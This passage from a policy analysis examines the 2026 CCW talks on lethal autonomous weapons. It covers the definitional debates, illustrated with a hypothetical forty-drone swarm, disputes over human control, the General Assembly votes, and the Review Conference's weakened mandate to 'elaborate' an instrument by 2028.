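Delegations also disagreed about whether the definition should depend on what a system is for or on what it can do. Israel preferred components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage, which would link them to those functions. The United Kingdom, Norway, Japan and others wanted "can". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 4 September that the agreed words were "is capable of", and that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter. A government therefore could not exempt a swarm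 that can strike without an operator's approval merely because its main mode requires approval for each strike.

### Forty drones sent at a known formation

The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes systems when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the "specific target or specific group of targets". This exception resembles the US military's directive, which, as Sari notes, classes weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

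Suppose the operators find a column of forty armoured vehicles on a road and send the forty drones to attack it. The chair gave "a particular formation that the personnel identified" as an example of a specific group. Norway had used a very similar example, a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. The swarm would therefore fall outside the definition, even though the drones decide among themselves which drone hits which vehicle. The limits on scale, the rule on changed parameters and the provision for deactivation would not apply to it.

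IHL would still apply. Sari writes that operators who choose a specific target in advance must verify that it is a military objective before they launch. The operators here can do so because they can see the column. One careful check of the column may be better than forty hurried checks of single vehicles, so the exception makes sense when the drones arrive soon afterwards.

Exempting a weapon because a person chose its target makes less sense if the drones take an hour to arrive and the column they were sent to attack has meanwhile entered a town. Brazil worried about such cases and did not want governments to exempt a weapon on that basis alone when its operators could not predict the circumstances of the attack. The chair proposed that operators should also have to determine "the moment of engagement". The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement", and the United States suggested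 "timing of attack".

Singapore replied that nobody can determine circumstances such as a change in the weather or the enemy's next move, and that operators can only take account of what they anticipate. China observed that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their users never know the exact moment of engagement. Requiring that knowledge would bring many ordinary weapons into the definition. Israel wanted no further condition, arguing that a human has already made the critical decision by choosing the target.

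The chair's recorded understanding covers who chose the group, but not how long the choice stays valid. Norway read "group" narrowly, as targets close together in space and time. If the column scattered, its vehicles would at some point stop being such a group, and drones that went looking for them would then be carrying out a search. Neither Norway nor the chair specified when that would happen.

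### Forty drones sent to search an area

Now suppose the commander orders the same swarm to find and destroy any armoured vehicle in an area of 25 square kilometres during the next half hour. The operators have chosen a category, and the drones determine which objects belong to it. According to the chair's recorded understanding, choosing only a category does not exempt the system, so the rules for autonomous weapons apply.

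The commander must first be able to anticipate and limit the effects. France explained that this means reasonably expecting the weapon to strike a specific military objective and cause only limited incidental harm. The commander would need to know whether the drones might mistake an armoured ambulance for a troop carrier and whether civilians are likely to be near the targets, but probably not which drone will attack which vehicle. Because tests of single drones do not show how a leaderless swarm will behave, the prohibition could rule out some swarms in busy areas.

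The commander in the example has set a type of target, an area and a duration. If the final clause refers to scale without mentioning engagements, these limits may well be enough to satisfy it. The swarm could then make forty strikes based on one decision, and in practice only the number of drones launched would limit the number of strikes.

Another rule would require a human to authorise certain changes a swarm makes to its own instructions. By September the draft applied this to "material" changes in the parameters of the mission, a term New Zealand had suggested to cover small changes with significant effects. Drones that swap targets because one of them has crashed would probably not be making a material change, but drones that run out of armoured vehicles to attack and switch to fuel trucks clearly would be. Belgium wanted the authorisation to come from someone operating the system,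 so that an employee of the manufacturer could not approve the change.

Türkiye wanted weapons that lose contact with their operators under jamming to keep enough autonomy to defend themselves and finish their missions. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that the rule allows autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a human has already authorised. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. Under Israel's version, the swarm could add the fuel trucks itself if they were lawful targets, which would largely remove the human decision that the clause was meant to protect.

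The provision on deactivation is easier for a swarm to satisfy. The December text accepted self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms as an alternative to an operator's command, so a timer that disables all the drones after thirty minutes might be enough even if the operator loses contact with them. But the timer would not help if civilians entered the area after ten minutes. India said operators cannot always deactivate a weapon in time, and the United States proposed requiring deactivation only "to the extent feasible", once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose.

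Sari raises a more basic problem with the search. The duty to verify a target concerns the actual person or object under attack, and before launch nobody knows which vehicles the drones will find. He concludes that the commander cannot fully meet this duty at launch, though he says the ICRC holds that they must. If Sari is right, operators, machines or both must do some of the verification while the swarm is searching. In a short attack, the swarm would have to do much of the identification itself.

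### Control when the swarm is out of contact

Delegations spent much of 1 September on what people must still do after launch. The agreed report has the phrase "control and human judgement", reversing the order of the December text. The United States had argued that the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons have contained automated controls for decades. Israel thought "human judgement and control" could suggest that someone must continuously control the weapon.

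Egypt and Pakistan preferred the original order because a person must judge what the law requires before deciding how to control the weapon. Pakistan also feared that "control" without "human" would let governments argue that a machine could control itself. China sided with them on the wording, although it regards judgement as part of human control. India was comfortable with the new phrase.

Few delegations demanded constant direct control. Ireland, Pakistan, the ICRC and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots accepted that the rules need not require it, and Türkiye stated for the record that this was its understanding. But Sri Lanka called "indirect" control a legal loophole that would let machines attack without active supervision in real time.

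The harder question was whether a sound decision before launch could be enough. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this determination could replace control. Ireland proposed requiring that people also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

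If a line of cars carrying civilians entered the area during the search, the commander could argue under the chair's proposal that they had made a proper assessment before launch. Ireland's proposal would require someone to be able to act on the new situation, and a swarm built to continue fighting without a link might not meet that requirement.

Germany, Finland and Singapore thought Ireland's last phrase came too close to requiring constant control. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a person may have only seconds to react. Finland added that after a certain point only onboard software can still call off an attack. Norway offered a reasonable middle position, under which people must be able to make a new judgement whenever the law requires one, including when circumstances change. Nobody would have to watch every drone, but a swarm that nobody can contact would be difficult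 to justify where civilians may appear.

The United States rejected control and judgement as legal standards. In its view, IHL requires people to make certain judgements in good faith on the information available, but does not require them to find specifically that each use will be lawful. It considered a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm to be always necessary. In response to Ireland, it offered a further measure, for people to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible". Pakistan welcomed the idea that people should give effect to their judgements, but noted that acting with care is different from being able to stop a weapon. A diligent commander might still be unable to recall the forty drones.

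India saw the listed measures as options and thought a state might use one or two of them. At the preparatory meeting after the report's adoption, Russia called human control important for complying with IHL but wanted each state to decide the forms and methods of that control. The ICRC considered all the measures necessary, though their details would vary from case to case. It asked for control over a weapon's effects rather than constant control over the weapon itself, and noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration.

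Before the session, the ICRC had asked for two stricter rules in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The other would limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The swarm searching for armoured fighting vehicles could satisfy both rules, but under them the same forty drones could not lawfully search for soldiers or for pick-up trucks in temporary military use. Neither rule was among the main changes the chair announced on 3 September.

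## The dispute over a treaty, from the 2023 General Assembly vote to November 2026

Every party to the CCW has a veto, so the governments that wanted a treaty also took the issue of autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. All 193 UN members can vote there, including more than 60 that have not joined the CCW, and a majority can pass a resolution over the objections of Russia or the United States. The Assembly can commission a study, call consultations or open treaty negotiations, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding.

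Other governments insist on the CCW because the main military powers take part in it. At the September 2026 meeting to prepare the Review Conference, Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. India warned against "parallel mandates", and South Korea feared that separate efforts would produce incoherent norms. The CCW's consensus rule also suits any government that wants no new law, such as Russia, which told the same meeting it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions.

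### The General Assembly votes

Austria and other states brought Resolution 78/241 to the General Assembly in 2023. It asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, and on the role of people in the use of force, and to report in 2024. The Assembly adopted it that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and the abstaining states included China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye.

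Austria hosted a conference in Vienna in April 2024, and more than 140 states attended. The Austrian chair's summary called for urgent work towards a legal instrument.

Secretary-General António Guterres went further in his report that summer and repeated his call for a binding treaty by 2026. He wanted to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control or oversight and cannot comply with IHL, and to regulate the rest. As with Draft Protocol VI, a weapon would have to meet both conditions to be banned, so a swarm outside human control might escape the ban if its use complied with IHL.

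In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. At least 96 states took part on 12 and 13 May 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025). The organisers wanted to discuss topics the expert group had not covered and to include delegations that do not attend it. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many participants called for a new treaty.

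On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a text calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. The four opponents in 2023 had included India but not the United States.

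The 163 states that voted in favour did not necessarily support a treaty. The text uses the word "instrument", so a government that would accept only voluntary rules could vote for it. The text also left negotiations to the CCW, where the two most powerful of the five opponents could block them.

### How many governments were ready to negotiate

Estimates of support for a treaty vary because they measure different things. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that, by October 2026, 130 countries had signalled support for new law at some point. Fewer had said they were ready to start negotiating; Human Rights Watch (2026) put the number at 76 in September, including 70 CCW parties.

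Those 70 make up about 55 per cent of the convention's 128 parties. Many of them had joined group statements at the expert group's last session, where Brazil spoke for 47 states and Algeria for the African parties. Midway through the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, 98, for states in favour of a binding instrument.

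### What the main powers asked for

At the September meeting, the governments most reluctant to accept binding rules all wanted to continue talks in the CCW. Russia said the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions". India asked for enough time to deliberate and suggested states could also compare how they applied the agreed elements at home. It did not want to stigmatise the technology, and it noted that countries face different security situations. Israel said the September report did not prejudge the legal nature of any outcome and that others should read it that way.

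The United States argued that an instrument would need more detailed legal and technical work than before. It proposed a mandate of several years, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges on national practice. Some of these measures would help governments work out how to test swarms, but the exchanges would not impose limits on any government.

China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the convention and asked for a mandate that all parties could accept, but did not say whether the result should be binding.

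The large European powers took different positions. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations but was ready to look for wording that everyone could accept. Germany wanted to deepen work on a "meaningful instrument". The United Kingdom mainly wanted to preserve the September consensus. According to Guardian reporting relayed by Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), France and Germany were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October, but the United Kingdom did not join them.

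Supporters of negotiations were also unhappy with omissions from the expert group's final report. Brazil and the ICRC regretted the loss of a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Norway pointed out that the report did not require a human to authorise material changes to a mission, and France listed limits on such changes among the missing subjects. Both gaps affect swarms. For instance, the agreed elements do not specifically require a person to approve a swarm's switch from targeting armoured vehicles to targeting fuel trucks. Norway and the ICRC wanted negotiators to settle such questions, whereas the United States treated unresolved issues as a reason for more expert work first.

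Austria replied that another mandate to deliberate would solve none of them. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days at most if governments merely renewed the old mandate.

### One year, two years or five

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable. An expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year. Løvold notes that the proposal contained no specific prohibitions, but it would have made the September elements the basis for the talks.

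On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a slower version. It provided for 15 days of negotiations in 2027 and another 15 in 2028, followed by a draft protocol. That was five more days of negotiations than in the seven states' plan. The extra year might have helped with technical questions, but it also gave opponents more time to delay.

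The United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). So governments disagreed about what the talks should produce and how long they should take.

### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November

The conference began with a dispute over procedure. The day before it opened, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observer organisations, including the European Union, speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, which delayed the substantive debate.

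Schialer's two-year plan nevertheless won the backing of a clear majority early in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It describes a series of drafts, each weaker on the central point than the supporters of a treaty had wanted:

- By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, the usual sign that delegations have not agreed on wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
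- On Friday afternoon a new draft suggested a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing IHL and add rules only "where appropriate". Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During Friday night, this became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding "elements" and no such presumption.
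- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The idea of mixing binding and non-binding parts had not come from opponents of a treaty. Switzerland and Norway had said in September that they could accept such a mix, although both wanted it to include binding rules. By the early hours of Saturday, the majority had given up any guarantee of binding rules, but Russia still objected. Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

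Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. But the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed the main point, that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", in an AFP report published by The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties adopted the result before 5 a.m.

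### What "elaborate" commits governments to

The new mandate, agreed in 2026, asks governments to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The 2021 Review Conference had already asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reproduced in United Nations, 2022), and in 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument". Each mandate asked for something more concrete than the last, which is some progress over five years.

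The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments completed that convention in 2024. But the cybercrime mandate specified a convention, whereas the one on autonomous weapons leaves the legal form open and the expert group is to make a recommendation on it, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Since the group works by consensus, any party can block a recommendation for binding rules.

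It is less clear how the final mandate treats the September elements, because neither Løvold nor the main news agency reports described this. The expert group had recommended that the conference endorse them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", which would let governments reopen any element, including the limit on the scale of an operation. Thöni said the next two years should establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones governments can regulate, so the two-tier approach may well survive even though the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped.

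Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is largely right about Russia but overstated for the United States, which had sought five years and an explicitly non-binding outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The ICRC said it regretted the outcome and again asked for a binding treaty.

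### Whether to leave the CCW

Human Rights Watch (2022) had already argued for negotiating outside the CCW, which it thought unlikely to produce a treaty because the parties lack a common purpose, need consensus, face no deadlines and sometimes threaten to exclude other participants. The November conference supported most of this argument. The parties did set a target of 2028, but the previous deadline had led to a report and then another mandate, and their most recent protocol dates from 2003.

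Governments have twice before gone outside the CCW to ban a weapon. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines without banning them, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate separately, and they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines the next year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations, and states adopted a treaty banning them in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

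The Arms Trade Treaty is a third precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within days.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to another route, within the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General must then ask all parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. The 70 parties counted by Human Rights Watch would be enough if all of them agreed. But some might hesitate to bypass Russia and the United States, and even if a majority convenes a conference, objections there may still prevent it from adopting a protocol. Panama said in September that the option was worth exploring.

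Singapore gave the clearest argument for keeping the talks in the convention. It called a binding instrument the "gold standard" but said one would hardly be effective unless the states with significant capabilities in these weapons joined. Some supporters of a treaty share part of this concern. South Africa, for example, wanted a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks out of the convention. The Philippines in effect answered both by saying that the issue concerns every country and that the great military powers should not be the main ones discussing it.

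A treaty binds only the states that join it. If governments outside the CCW agreed to cap the number of strikes a swarm may make on one human decision, the cap would not apply to an American, Chinese or Russian swarm. It could put members at a disadvantage, and a member defending itself against a neighbour's unrestricted swarms would find the cap hard to keep. A similar problem has already arisen with the landmine treaty, which Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all decided in 2025 to leave because of the threat from Russia.

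Supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions treaties argue that the treaties made these weapons less acceptable even among states that never joined. This effect is real but limited, since the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. It could be weaker for swarms. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but the same swarm might wait for an operator's approval in one mission and strike without it in the next, with only a software setting changed.

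A treaty without the main powers could still help control the supply of autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors can easily buy or build some of these weapons. If so, the countries that make and sell drones or their parts matter too, and many of them could join a treaty that the United States and Russia reject. Rules on transfers would bind companies in those countries regardless of the customer. They would do much less to limit swarms that the major powers build for themselves. Those powers take part in the CCW talks but have not accepted a limit there.
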